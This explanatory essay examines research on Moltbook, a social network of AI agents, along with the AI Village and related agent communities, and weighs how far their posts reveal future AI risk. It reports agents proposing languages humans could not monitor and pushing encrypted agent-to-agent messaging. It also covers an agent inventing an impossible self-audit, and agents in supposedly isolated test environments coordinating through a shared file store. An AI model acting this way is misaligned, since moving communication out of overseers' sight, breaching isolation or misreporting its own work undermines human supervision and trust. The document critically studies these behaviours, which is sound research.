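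The results changed between versions of the paper. In the first, dated 7 February, Li scored 7,807 agents that had posted at least three times. Of these, 26.5% leaned autonomous, 36.8% leaned human and the rest were unclear. A revision later that month extended the data from ten days to fourteen and required at least five posts. The autonomous share fell to 15.3% and the human-influenced share rose to 54.8%. Within the revision, the autonomous share also varied over time, from 9.2% just before the shutdown to 47.9% just after it.

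Short posting histories make the score unreliable. Three posts give only two intervals, and an agent that posted at random times would have a 50% chance of scoring below 0.5. With five posts, the chance is still about 20%. The real error rate is probably lower, because most people post in bursts, which raises the score, and many agents posted far more than five times. But the method cannot classify most agents on Moltbook, because 82% of those in the revised dataset had posted fewer than five times. Li classed 2.7% of all authors as autonomous and 9.6% as human-influenced.

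Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, accepts that a regular schedule is good evidence of automation but argues that an irregular one proves little. Besides chance and outages, another agent's mention can trigger an agent early, a rate limit can delay it, and it stops if its operator closes the laptop or runs out of credit with the model's provider.

Moltbook added another source of irregularity on 5 February, in the middle of Li's observation period, when it cut the recommended interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that followed both instructions exactly, posting at ten four-hour intervals and then thirty half-hour ones, would score about 1.1 and count as human-influenced.

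The busiest accounts show that software can act at highly irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still running in March. Most acted every few minutes or faster, and one performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of about a hundredth of a second, which no human could do by hand. This is not a direct test of Li's score, because Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and Li's score uses only posts.

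A regular posting schedule doesn't show that an agent's ideas were its own. Suppose an operator writes once, in the personality file, that the agent is the prophet of a lobster god. The agent may then preach every four hours for months without another prompt, and Li's method would class it as autonomous. The score at best measures whether someone intervened recently. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes Moltbook's agents as closer to a "programmable persona" than to an independent actor.

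These problems also weaken the paper's most striking result, that none of six viral phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent. For each phenomenon, Li found the earliest post containing certain keywords and scored how autonomous its author was. The keywords for claims of consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. The author of that post is very unlikely to be responsible for the nearly 15,000 posts and comments that matched the same keywords.

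In the abstract of the revised paper, Li attributes four of the six phenomena to accounts with irregular timing, but the detailed results show only three. Li added anti-human manifestos as the fourth because they fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% after it, a drop Li explains by a lack of human prompting. But posts about "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's own instructions, also fell to about a quarter of their earlier share. A drop after the shutdown is therefore not a reliable sign that people had been writing the posts.

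There is better evidence that people were behind some of the famous examples. Li recounts that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots. Some led to human marketing accounts, and others showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

### Does the shutdown validate the method?

Li defends the timing score mainly with a natural experiment. Before reopening after its shutdown in early February, Moltbook reset every agent's access key. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the reopening, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that operators who had been prompting their agents by hand were the first to reconnect them.

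This evidence supports the method less well than it first seemed to, for several reasons. Every agent needed its operator to reconnect it, so an early return shows that the operator was paying attention. An operator who checks Moltbook every hour may still let the agent choose what to write. The revised paper also contradicts itself about who came back first. It explains the high autonomous share just after the reopening by saying that agents running on a heartbeat "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before the human operators, which cannot be true if the site had reset every key.

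The gap left by the shutdown may have produced the difference, since one long gap can be enough to make a regular agent look irregular. Any agent that posted both before and soon after the shutdown has such a gap in its record, and the paper's procedure removes only intervals shorter than one second. Agents that joined after the shutdown have no such gap. The early returners could therefore look irregular because more of them had been on the site before it closed.

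Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the paper's start and end times, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are almost 68 hours apart. The site was also active for part of that period. Li's data include comments from 2 February, Lewis quotes a post from that day, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around the same time.

The first version of the paper had other evidence for the timing score. Of the agents with the most erratic timing, 28.5% belonged to X accounts with no followers, compared with 18.3% of the most regular agents. Erratic agents also wrote more promotional material. Li argued that these relationships should not appear if the score captured only random variation. In the revision, which has more data, they have almost disappeared. Li interprets this as a sign that timing, content and ownership each measure something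 different, but by the reasoning of the first version, it counts against the timing score.

### Owners and bot farms

Most registered agents never posted or commented, so Wiz's finding that about 17,000 people owned 1.5 million agents doesn't show how concentrated the posting was. The agents' public profiles suggest far less concentrated ownership. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts listed as owners, all but eight with exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms, meaning groups of accounts under one person's control. But one person can open many X accounts. Of the owner accounts, 71.1% had the default picture and no biography, and the median number of followers was zero. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate text, in 13.7% of agents. In the largest case, agents under 136 names posted the same token-minting command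 2,411 times.

The most prolific bot farm in the early data consisted of four accounts named EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. They wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments that Li had collected by 5 February, or 32.4%, and almost all of those with a readable date were posted on 5 February. When several of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li first concluded that one person controlled all four, but was less certain in the revised paper because their comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts, which could mean several operators or one operator with many different prompts. The four accounts' share of all comments on Moltbook is unknown, because Li collected only some of the 3.86 million that Moltbook's own counts show for the fourteen days.

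Three of these accounts also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' dataset, with titles such as "Awakening to Autonomy". Zhang and colleagues take the scores as evidence that Moltbook rewarded attempts to talk agents out of their safety rules. But the scores are not a credible measure of agents' opinions. The top post had 730,718 upvotes in a dataset of 27,269 agents, and another post in the dataset included working code to exploit a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' later and much larger dataset, no post has more than 7,858 upvotes.

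### Degrees of human involvement

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from how quickly accounts posted comments. An agent called eudaemon_0 wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, nearly half of them within five seconds of the previous one, and Lewis takes this as ruling out a human operating the account. Ning Li treats similarly rapid comments from four accounts as proof of human manipulation. Speed can show that software sent the comments, but a person may have decided in advance what the software would say.

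The daily rhythm of activity is also ambiguous evidence of human prompting. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European working hours and inferred that people were running most agents interactively. But an unprompted agent would show the same rhythm if it ran on a laptop that its owner switched off at night. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) found only a modest rise in posts between 05:00 and 14:00 UTC, which is mostly night-time in North America.

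With such indirect evidence, estimates of human involvement vary widely. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) used posting patterns and statements in agents' profiles to estimate that people steered 15–20% of active posters to some degree. Li's data, from almost the same two weeks, gave 54.8%. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), based on 175,036 agents over 61 days, cannot determine whether any given agent is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one.

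Researchers who run their own agents don't have this problem. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a team running its own OpenClaw agents reports that most of the agents' seemingly autonomous actions still involved a person, who might notice a failure, restart a job or trigger a heartbeat by hand. The agents rarely took the initiative and tended to ask for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. They were not on Moltbook, but they ran on the scaffold that most Moltbook agents use. Nobody has a set of Moltbook posts whose origin is known, as Li acknowledges. Interviews could help fill this gap, although they depend on operators' memory and candour. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) asked operators to go through their agents' most recent posts and explain how they had changed the agents' instructions over time.

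The spread of the term isnād, one of the better-documented episodes, came partly from humans and partly from the agents themselves. AI-Noon was an assistant to a Muslim household in Singapore, configured with Sufi teachings and prayer reminders. On 29 January it wrote about isnād, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars examine to judge whether a saying attributed to Muhammad is authentic. According to Lewis, eudaemon_0 began using AI-Noon's religious vocabulary within hours. It then popularised isnād as a way of checking who had written and reviewed the skills that agents install. Over the twelve days of the dataset, the word appeared in 4,618 posts and comments by other agents, only 34 of which mentioned AI-Noon.

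The original idea came from the household's configuration. The agents appear to have put it to a new use and spread it themselves, although operators could have encouraged either. The episode suggests that agents on Moltbook sometimes passed ideas to one another, even though Li and colleagues found that they lacked lasting shared references. Twelve days is too short to tell whether this idea lasted.

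## What else could mislead an observer of these communities?

Even if nobody prompted an agent to write an alarming post, the post could still mislead an observer about future agents. The agent may have been playing a part it learned from science fiction, or a journalist may have picked the post out of thousands of dull ones. The table lists eight such confounds, with the direction in which each probably distorts estimates of future risk and a test that would expose it.

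| Confound | Future risk probably looks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play learned from forums and fiction | Larger | Give the same agents the same choice during ordinary work, away from any forum |
| Operators' standing instructions | Larger | Run agents with known instructions and change one at a time |
| Karma and memecoins | Larger | Hide votes and token prices from a random half of the agents |
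| Self-selection of hobbyists | Larger or smaller | Recruit operators at random from people who use agents at work |
| Press selection of screenshots | Larger | Draw posts at random and count the alarming ones |
| Short memory and time horizons | Smaller | Give some agents in the same community a longer memory or a stronger model |
| Low stakes | Larger for talk, smaller for action | Let agents win or lose something of value in a closed copy of the site |
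| Posts that return as training data | Larger in later communities | Train two copies of a model, one without the posts |

### Playing a part

Language models learn by predicting human text, including decades of forum threads and many stories about rebellious machines. An agent on a site that looks like Reddit will tend to write as people do on Reddit. *Moltbook*, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten survey of the forum's first days, describes several spin-off sites that gave agents other styles to imitate. Agents on AgentChan, a parody of the message board 4chan, copied that board's "greentext" format correctly but weren't especially offensive.

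Agents also invent experiences. One thanked another for a new workflow and said it used to spend weeks debating software architecture. Alexander points out that no model of the time could do that.

A more elaborate case appeared on 7 March in *What AI Agents Are Talking About*, a daily digest of Moltbook posts. An agent reported that it had logged 312 instructions from its operator, Ricky, over 30 days and had never asked a clarifying question. The audit can't have happened as described. The agent said it began the audit after a mistake three weeks earlier, but also that the audit took 30 days and a trial of a new rule another ten. It gave the number of lucky errors as 31 in one place and 19 in another. A week later, according to the *Moltbook Weekly Report* (2026), an agent called Hazel_OC mocked "30-day experiments that happened inside 8 seconds of compute" in one of the site's most upvoted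 posts. Hazel_OC also writes about an operator called Ricky and is probably the same agent.

Role-play may explain some of the apparent emotion too. For *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran an emotion classifier over Moltbook's English posts and comments, and it labelled 42.6% of the non-neutral ones as fear. They suggest that agents seem distressed about their own condition because the agents describe it in language learned entirely from humans. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The classifier also learned from human examples, so it may label a calm discussion of memory loss or stolen passwords as fear.

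### Standing instructions and the thirteen-agent experiment

An operator's standing instruction can influence every later post, even if the operator never returns. Alexander searched X for the prompts people had given their Moltbook agents and found only four people or agents willing to discuss them. Most described some version of "go viral" or "be crazy". Four is a tiny sample, and operators who publish their prompts may not be typical. But there was clearly some demand for attention. *What's Trending on Moltbook This Week*, a promotional article, advertised a "Viral Advisor" service that would analyse popular posts and tell an agent what to write. Introspective posts were doing well that week, so an agent using the service might have written one because it was told to.

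Wilson and colleagues wrote the agents' instructions themselves, so they didn't have to guess what they were. They compared one control agent with three groups of four. One group differed from the control in personality file, another in model, and the third in rules and memory. The table gives the range within each group. A question rate of 8% means eight question marks per hundred sentences, and the contradiction rate counts phrases such as "I disagree", "however" and "but" per hundred sentences.

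| What varied | Average words | Question rate | Contradiction rate | Communities visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 92 | 8% | 11% | 8 |
| Personality | 9–261 | 0–23% | 3–33% | 4–9 |
| Model | 96–216 | 0–3% | 14–20% | 1–6 |
| Rules and memory | 66–93 | 5–19% | 5–7% | 4–11 |

The abstract calls personality the dominant influence, but a later section concludes that no layer dominates. The later conclusion is better supported. The personality files contained direct instructions about the features that the researchers measured. The agent that asked no questions had been told never to ask any, and the agent with the highest contradiction rate had been told to play devil's advocate. The rules mostly concerned how freely an agent could act, and word counts hardly measure that.

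The comparisons with the control are also hard to interpret. A scheduled message prompted the control agent to engage according to its personality file, while the agents on other models were told only to engage with the platform. They therefore differed from the control in both model and instructions, and either could explain why all four had a higher contradiction rate. The agents in the "no memory" condition may also have retained earlier exchanges, because the researchers wiped their files but OpenClaw kept one continuous session running for each agent.

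The experiment had one agent per condition, so it is best read as a demonstration that a few lines of text can set an agent's style for a week. It didn't measure deception, collusion or obedience to harmful instructions. The shared checklist told every agent to comment on posts in each session, so the results can't show whether an agent would have talked without being told to. The same design could test the "go viral" explanation directly by giving several agents that instruction and several others a neutral one, then comparing how many alarming posts each group writes.

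### Karma and memecoins

Votes on Moltbook add to an agent's karma, a public score, and some agents tried to raise theirs. Scott Alexander's *Best Of Moltbook*, on Astral Codex Ten, notes that posts began to appear about what the top ten posts had in common. There was also money at stake in memecoins, joke cryptocurrency tokens whose price depends on attention. An agent called Shellraiser declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, more than the number of agents on the site. A memecoin in its name reached a nominal value of $4.35 million. Alexander doubted that figure and was sure that a human had organised the campaign. Someone who saw only a screenshot of the post and its votes could conclude that agents were choosing a leader, though it is more likely that a person was promoting a token.

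The evidence that karma changed what agents wrote is weaker. The agent with the impossible audit also claimed that votes had made it more timid. It said that posts challenging the consensus had fallen from 28% of its early output to 9% of its latest. This is poor evidence because the agent's numbers are unreliable, and Li and colleagues found no sign that feedback steered agents. Karma could still shape the forum through the operators, who can see which posts succeed and rewrite their agents' instructions.

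The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* reports that Li and colleagues saw memecoin-like tokens spread across thousands of posts and took this as a sign that agents can coordinate quickly when there is something to gain. But operators could have produced the same pattern by giving many agents the same minting command. If the agents did respond to the incentive themselves, the finding is more worrying than most of Moltbook's manifestos, because future agents that buy, sell and negotiate will have incentives too.

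### Who joined, and which posts became famous

The people who connected agents to Moltbook in its first weeks were unusual because they had to be willing to give new software access to their files and accounts, and able to keep it running. A Platformer writer had recently given up on OpenClaw, judging it unsafe for anyone without serious technical expertise (*Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*). Those who stayed were probably more tolerant of risk than most people, and more interested in strange behaviour or quick profits.

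This selection could make risk look higher or lower than it is. Hobbyists who enjoy provocation will produce more threatening posts than a company's customer service department would. But few of their agents had anything to bargain over, so the forum offered little opportunity for the conflict and collusion that might arise between agents working for rival businesses. Reweighting the results for a different mix of operators would require knowing each operator's aims, which the public data don't include.

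Journalists and social media users then selected from what this group's agents wrote. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, ran under a headline about agents starting a religion and plotting to overthrow humans. Platformer found that many of the most popular posts about Moltbook on X were fake.

Authentic screenshots can also mislead because the forum is so large. Dube and colleagues collected 361,605 posts from its first three weeks. If one post in 10,000 were alarming, that collection would contain about 36 alarming posts, enough for a news site to report a new one every day for a month. Among the posts with a recognisable topic, 28.0% were about science and technology, 22.8% about economy and finance, and 10.3% about philosophy and opinion.

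The agents did often write about themselves, as press coverage suggested. The same researchers found that about 21% of posts were on topics such as the agents' own identity, abilities or experiences. Observers who saw only the screenshots would have correctly concluded that the theme was common but misjudged how often it took a threatening form.

Fortune (2026) compared the reaction to these communities with a scare in 2017, when two Facebook bots drifted from ordinary English during a bargaining experiment and some newspapers described a secret language. Dhruv Batra, an AI researcher who worked on that experiment, told the magazine that such episodes reveal "more about ourselves than the bots". His point explains why people overreact, but it doesn't help an observer decide whether a particular post is a warning.

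### Weak agents with little to lose

The agents' short memories and short time horizons probably make future risk look smaller than it is. Alexander noted that Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models available at the time, had a time horizon of about four hours. A person could invent a religion and write its manifesto in four hours, but not build a lasting church. Moltbook's agents seemed to have the same limit. After three days, the site was full of abandoned projects. Most had involved only the agent that started them, and a few had drawn one or two offers of help that came to nothing.

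Agents also knew little about their own community. According to The Decoder, Li and colleagues published 45 posts asking about influential users and notable posts. Only 15 received comments. Five of those drew answers that named a user or post, and most of the names were invalid or referred to something that didn't exist. Dube and colleagues argue that apparent social learning on Moltbook is mostly agents responding to the text in front of them at that moment.

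One possible exception suggests that memory might matter a lot. The agent eudaemon_0 picked up the Islamic distinction between *ikhlas* (sincerity) and *riya* (showing off) from AI-Noon and raised it constantly. Alexander guessed that a messaging app made by eudaemon_0's operator kept the idea permanently in the agent's prompt. If so, a small change to memory turned a passing remark into a fixation. Removing the app and checking whether eudaemon_0 raised the idea less often would have tested the guess.

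The failure of the early projects is little reassurance, because time horizons have since grown quickly. Moltbook's agents also never got far enough to show what they would do once such projects could succeed. An agent can post a plan to overthrow humanity without losing anything, even when it has nothing to gain by trying to carry the plan out. Alexander thought that if the agents became more competent, their safety training might make them stop when a plot became real, or the strange setting might already have weakened that training.

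A few interactions had small stakes. One agent offered others a dollar's worth of cryptocurrency to review a product and post about it, and at least one of them seems to have done the work and been paid. But a market where agents could hire humans for small tasks had no participants. A closed copy of the forum where agents could earn or lose a real budget would provide better evidence than either case.

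### A thousand agents can amount to ten observations

If the agents in a community share a model, they also share its tendencies, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 independent agents would. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average.

If *n* measurements are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/*n*. If every pair of measurements has the same correlation *r*, the variance of the average is larger:

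$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+(n-1)r\right)$$

Setting this equal to σ²/*n*<sub>eff</sub> gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With *n* = 1,000 and *r* = 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9, and the effective sample size is 1,000/100.9, or about 9.9. The thousand agents carry about as much information as ten independent ones. Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective size can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 10 here.

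A greater variety of models helps much more. Suppose the 1,000 agents run on five unrelated models, 200 on each, with a correlation of 0.1 between agents on the same model and none between agents on different models. Each group of 200 is then equivalent to about 9.6 independent agents, and the whole community to about 48.

Nobody has published a value of *r* for Moltbook, and it would differ between behaviours. *Roundup #34*, a personal newsletter, claims that most of the agents run on Claude models but gives no source. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, nine of the thirteen agents ran on the same Gemini model. Researchers could estimate *r* by putting many agents in the same situation and checking whether agents on the same model behave more alike than agents on different models. Shared scaffolds, default files and reading material would raise the correlation further.

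Uniformity among agents weakens conclusions about agents in general, but future networks may be uniform too. If one company runs a billion agents on a single model, their correlated behaviour is part of the risk. For example, if 1,000 agents each have a 2% chance of obeying a harmful instruction, the expected number that obey is 20, whatever the correlation. With independent agents, the standard deviation is about 4, so the number will rarely be far from 20. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 45, and anything from almost none to more than a hundred becomes plausible. An observer who saw only a quiet day could then badly underestimate how many agents would obey on the worst day.

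Dependence can also develop between generations of agents. Dube and colleagues released their collection of Moltbook posts under a licence that permits reuse, and the web now holds much commentary on the site. A later model trained on this material could learn that agents on a forum are expected to found religions and complain about their owners. If agents running on that model then did so, their community would look like independent confirmation of the old one.

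Posts from these communities could enter the training data of later models. Unlike the other confounds, this could change how future agents behave as well as what an observer concludes about them. No published study appears to have measured the effect. Comparing models from before and after January 2026 wouldn't isolate it, because newer models differ in many other ways. A fairer first test would be to train two copies of a small model, one with the posts and one without.

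### Did half of Moltbook's posts show a desire for self-improvement?

One easily quoted result shows how these problems combine. *52.5% of Moltbook posts show desire for self-improvement* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, checked 1,000 of the 16,844 posts its author had collected on 31 January for 48 safety-related traits from a framework for testing language models. The author called the headline result a wake-up call because a drive to self-improve could one day lead to a takeoff, a rapid and self-sustaining rise in AI capability.

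The main weakness is construct validity, because one label can cover both dangerous and ordinary behavior. "Desire for self-improvement" could describe an agent that wants more computing power to escape its operator's control, and some agents reportedly did discuss acquiring computing power and evading oversight. But it could also describe an agent that wants to keep better notes or stop repeating a mistake. Many posts are probably of the second kind. Dube and colleagues read 300 posts by hand and found that 103 concerned the agent's own work.

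OpenClaw's default files encourage posts about self-improvement. They include an instruction to record mistakes "so future-you doesn't repeat it" and a personality file that describes the agent as "becoming someone". Wilson and colleagues reprinted these files from a version released in April, so the wording in January may have been different. If it was similar, an agent could score as wanting to improve itself simply because it was following the instructions in its files.

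Sampling error is a much smaller problem, at least for describing Moltbook on that day. A random sample of 1,000 posts has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. For a claim about AI agents in general, the margin could be wider, because shared models can make the posts correlated. If the correlation were 0.1, the sample would be only as informative as about ten independent observations, and the margin would be about 31 points.

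A comparison group would make the figure much more informative. Someone could apply the same scoring to a human programming forum, where people also discuss better tools and lessons learned. If half of those posts were also scored as having "desired self-improvement", the Moltbook result would mainly reflect how people and agents talk about work. A separate count of posts in which agents sought more resources or less oversight would better measure the danger the author had in mind.

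### Real causes, real effects and the strike of 1 March

Alexander proposed judging agents' posts by whether they have real causes and real effects outside the forum, which avoids having to decide whether the agents are conscious or merely pretending. Suppose an agent complains that its human is making it work on an annoying cryptocurrency site. The complaint has a real cause if the agent is working on such a site and complains more when the project goes badly. It has a real effect if the agent later tends to choose other work when it can.

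On this view, pretending to do something can amount to doing it. Alexander imagines someone who plays a barbarian warlord at a fair so faithfully that they recruit a horde, rob the bank and overthrow the mayor. It would hardly matter whether they were still playing. Most of Moltbook failed the test because its agents announced things but didn't follow through, and Alexander concluded that the site was "not too real yet".

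The two halves of the test need to be applied together. Shellraiser's campaign may have moved real money, but if a human organised it, we learn little from it about the agents' own tendencies. An agent's expressed frustration could be accurate and still have no consequences.

One clear example is a strike proposed by an agent called ClaudeAlliance. It suggested that agents protest against the companies that supply their models, rather than against their users, by switching to open-source models for 24 hours, provisionally on 1 March 2026. When Scott Alexander reported the plan on Astral Codex Ten on 2 February, two other agents, DialecticalBot and DialecticClawd, had offered to join. Alexander said that even a small strike would count as the kind of real effect he was looking for, but he wondered how agents with a four-hour time horizon could organise anything a month ahead.

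There is no good evidence that the strike happened. The digest of 7 March and the weekly report for 9–15 March feature no posts about one. *The Moltbook Phenomenon*, an essay about Meta's purchase of the site, states that agents "staged a labor strike", but the only details it gives are of manifestos demanding a 24-hour switch to open-source models. The essay also describes religions that banned certain software calls on the Sabbath. Alexander had raised almost the same rule as a hypothetical example, so the essay seems to have reported both a plan and a hypothetical as real events.

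The sharp drop in daily posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues found around 1 March could mislead someone looking for a strike. It coincided with Moltbook's rewritten checklist, and the plan was to change models, not to stop posting. Configuration files or providers' usage records could show whether the agents switched models on the planned day and switched back afterwards. Without such records, a strike by three agents could easily have gone unnoticed. If the strike never took place, that is weak evidence about how agents able to keep to a plan for a month would behave.

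## What can be learned by watching agents in the wild?

Open communities of agents can produce behaviour that no experimenter planned. On Moltbook, an agent called eudaemon_0 took a method for authenticating the sayings of Muhammad and applied it to downloaded software. Nobody would have written a safety test for this, and such tests can find only the behaviour their designers thought to look for. This is the main argument for studying agent communities as natural history. A young science also needs descriptions before it can have theories.

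The idea predates Moltbook. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan et al., 2019) proposed that researchers study AI systems partly as biologists study animals, by observing them in their usual surroundings. This was not meant to shift blame to the machines. An owner is responsible if their dog bites someone, but studying dogs still helps to predict bites. The programme covers single machines, groups of machines, and mixed groups of machines and people. Moltbook fits best among the mixed groups, because operators and the site's staff shaped much of what the agents did.

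Rahwan and colleagues organised the programme around four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animals. For an agent that preaches a religion on a forum, the question of mechanism is what produces the sermons now, which might be a line in its personality file. Development concerns how the agent came to preach, through its training, its operator's edits and its own notes. Function concerns what the preaching achieves, such as attracting votes or promoting the operator's token. Evolution concerns how preaching agents became common, perhaps because operators copied one another's files. Reading the forum won't fully answer any of these questions, but it is how people found out that agents were preaching.

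Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, took a similar approach to Moltbook in its first week. *Into the mist* (Clark, 2026) called it the first "agent ecology" to combine scale with the messiness of the real world, though Chirper.ai, an earlier public network for AI accounts, makes "first" doubtful. The essay's questions are more useful. What happens when agents have a currency to trade with, or pay people to do tasks? What if a developer trains new models on the forum's best discussions? Could agents use the site as a shared scratchpad to influence newcomers or to coordinate on a large scale? Clark also predicted that all of this would happen unusually quickly, but a week of posts and an unused market for hiring humans were little evidence for that.

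### The AI Village

The AI Village has one important advantage over Moltbook as a place to watch agents, because the people who run it know what instructions they gave. AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, set it up in 2025 with four agents running for two hours a day. By the time *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) described it, 27 agents were running for eight hours a day, raising the daily total from 8 agent-hours to 216. Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer and regards it as a field site, not a controlled experiment.

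Each agent has its own virtual computer and memory file, and the agents communicate through a group chat, email and shared documents. They pursue each goal for one to three weeks. Goals have included opening merchandise stores, reducing global poverty and giving one another therapy. Every few weeks the agents can choose individual goals, and one was to build a bot that fetches NASA's picture of the day.

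The agents act in a loop. The scaffold sends an agent a prompt containing its identity, the current goal, recent chat messages, its memory file and some of its recent computer activity. The agent reasons about what to do and takes one action, such as a click or a message. After 40 actions it has to decide what to add to its memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary.

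Kozobarich describes two ways an agent's notes can go wrong. The agent may leave something out and repeat work it has already done. It may also record a tentative conclusion as settled, for example that it has checked a document thoroughly, which is harder to notice. During a session the agent can check such a claim against its action log. Several summaries later, only the claim is left, without the doubts that should have gone with it, and the agent may invent an explanation to fill a gap. Other agents can then copy the invention into their own documents and build on it. Testing one agent's memory would not measure how far such an error spreads, so someone would have to trace individual errors from agent to agent through the logs.

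The agents write as if they recognise the problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote about how it would read its own memory the next day: "I will trust that the bullet points capture the truth." A language model can produce that sentence without acting any differently, so the agents' working habits are better evidence. They leave handoff notes, lessons learned and even poems for their future selves, but then don't go back to them. They write onboarding guides without directing newcomers to them, and rediscover lessons already in the archive.

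Kozobarich compares these unread archives with TerraLingua, an experiment in which agents in a simulated world could leave written artefacts behind. Information lasted better when later agents read, changed and recombined the artefacts, while unused artefacts did little to create a collective memory.

The Village's agents still make little use of its archive, even though newer models have joined and the agents can now search the Village's history. This counts against the explanation that they ignored old records because they couldn't find them. Models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI have all written about losing information or relying on stale records, so the cause is probably not specific to one developer. It could be the memory system they share, or something common to current language models. Running the same models with a different memory system would help show which. It would be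 just as hard to attribute any improvement since 2025 to newer models, because the number of agents, their hours and their tools have also changed.

### Invented words and proposed languages

Some of the most alarming posts on Moltbook proposed a language that humans could not monitor. One agent can propose a language in a single post, so it matters more whether other agents used it. Moltspeak, which Lewis cites, had a version number and its own community. According to the title of its announcement on 31 January, six agents designed it while arguing about whether it should exist. This is evidence that agents proposed a language, and perhaps that they developed it together, but not that they conversed in it.

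Some of the apparent demand for secrecy was advertising. Platformer reports that several viral posts about agents wanting to communicate privately seem to have promoted commercial services. On Moltbook itself, the agent eudaemon_0 campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents and favoured an app its operator had made. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that this looked more like excessive loyalty to a human than rebellion, and that a human may have directly controlled some of it.

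*AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli, 2026) followed newly coined names through 2,557,395 messages from 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 simpler grid worlds and a public social network. In every setting, the agents coined many names, but few became shared. Agents were more likely to adopt a name they had been exposed to, and adoption was highest near the agent that coined it. Shorter names did better in the towns and on the social network.

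These results could partly reflect agents repeating what they saw. Shared training could also explain them, since agents on the same model might independently come up with the same name. But in a follow-up experiment, separate populations settled on different conventions. Shared training alone should have pushed them towards the same ones, so it is probably not the whole explanation. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for studying how communication develops in such populations.

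*Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) draws examples of what spreads among agents from Emergence World, where researchers watched eight small groups of agents for days or weeks. Agents in one group began calling outside reviewers "cold hands", and agents in another said "the ledger remembers" to warn that an agent's record could hurt it later. Nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it, and they soon used them without explanation.

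A few shared expressions do not amount to a secret language. "Cold hands" is ordinary English, and a person who read the whole conversation could probably work out what it meant. Someone who checked only a sample of messages might not, so even innocent jargon can make agents harder to supervise. The names that spread across a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals. Agents in one town coined a burst of new names after trying to write outside their simulation, but this is a single case, and the attempt may have just given them more things to name.

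Collecting new words from agents is easier than showing that agents use them. For Antikythera's *The Silicon Interior*, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas studied Moltbook using an "AI anthropologist", itself an agent. Antikythera's *Agentic AI's Emergent Phenomenological Lexicon* presents the terms the anthropologist gathered from agents' conversations about being agents. Such a lexicon could include words that one agent used once, or the anthropologist's own phrasing. The Decoder reports that Li and colleagues found Moltbook's overall vocabulary did not stabilize, as new word sequences kept appearing while old ones faded.

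### When a pattern doesn't reveal its cause

Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Microphysics* that observation can establish a regular pattern without showing which conditions are enough to produce it. In a deployed system, the platform's design, the mix of models, human intervention and timing jointly produce what people see. The paper draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which each simulated household has only a mild preference for neighbours like itself, yet the neighbourhoods become sharply divided. An observer who saw only the final map might wrongly infer that the households were strongly prejudiced.

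Pierucci and colleagues propose that researchers try to reproduce a pattern of behaviour from explicit rules. They first pick a risk, such as collusion, from a taxonomy. They then write down local conditions that might produce it, including who can see whose messages and what each agent remembers, and run agents under those conditions. If the risk appears, they use the same set-up to test ways of preventing it. Finally, they compare the results with data from real deployments.

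The last stage is needed because a successful simulation shows only that the chosen rules can produce the pattern, and other rules might produce it too. The method therefore needs field observations at the end, and also at the beginning, since a taxonomy can list only the risks that someone has imagined or seen. The field data also have to be good. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between the simulation and the field data could mean that the rules are incomplete or that confounds distorted the observations.

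A supporter of natural history can accept this objection and still defend the work, because one authentic case is enough to show that a behaviour can occur, and a hypothesis only has to be worth testing. In July 2026, for example, agents in OpenAI test environments that were meant to be isolated from one another found that they shared a store of files, and they used it to organise. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) followed up this incident by testing small groups in which two agents each held half of a computation. With a shared store, the pair succeeded in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in another. With private stores, it never succeeded.

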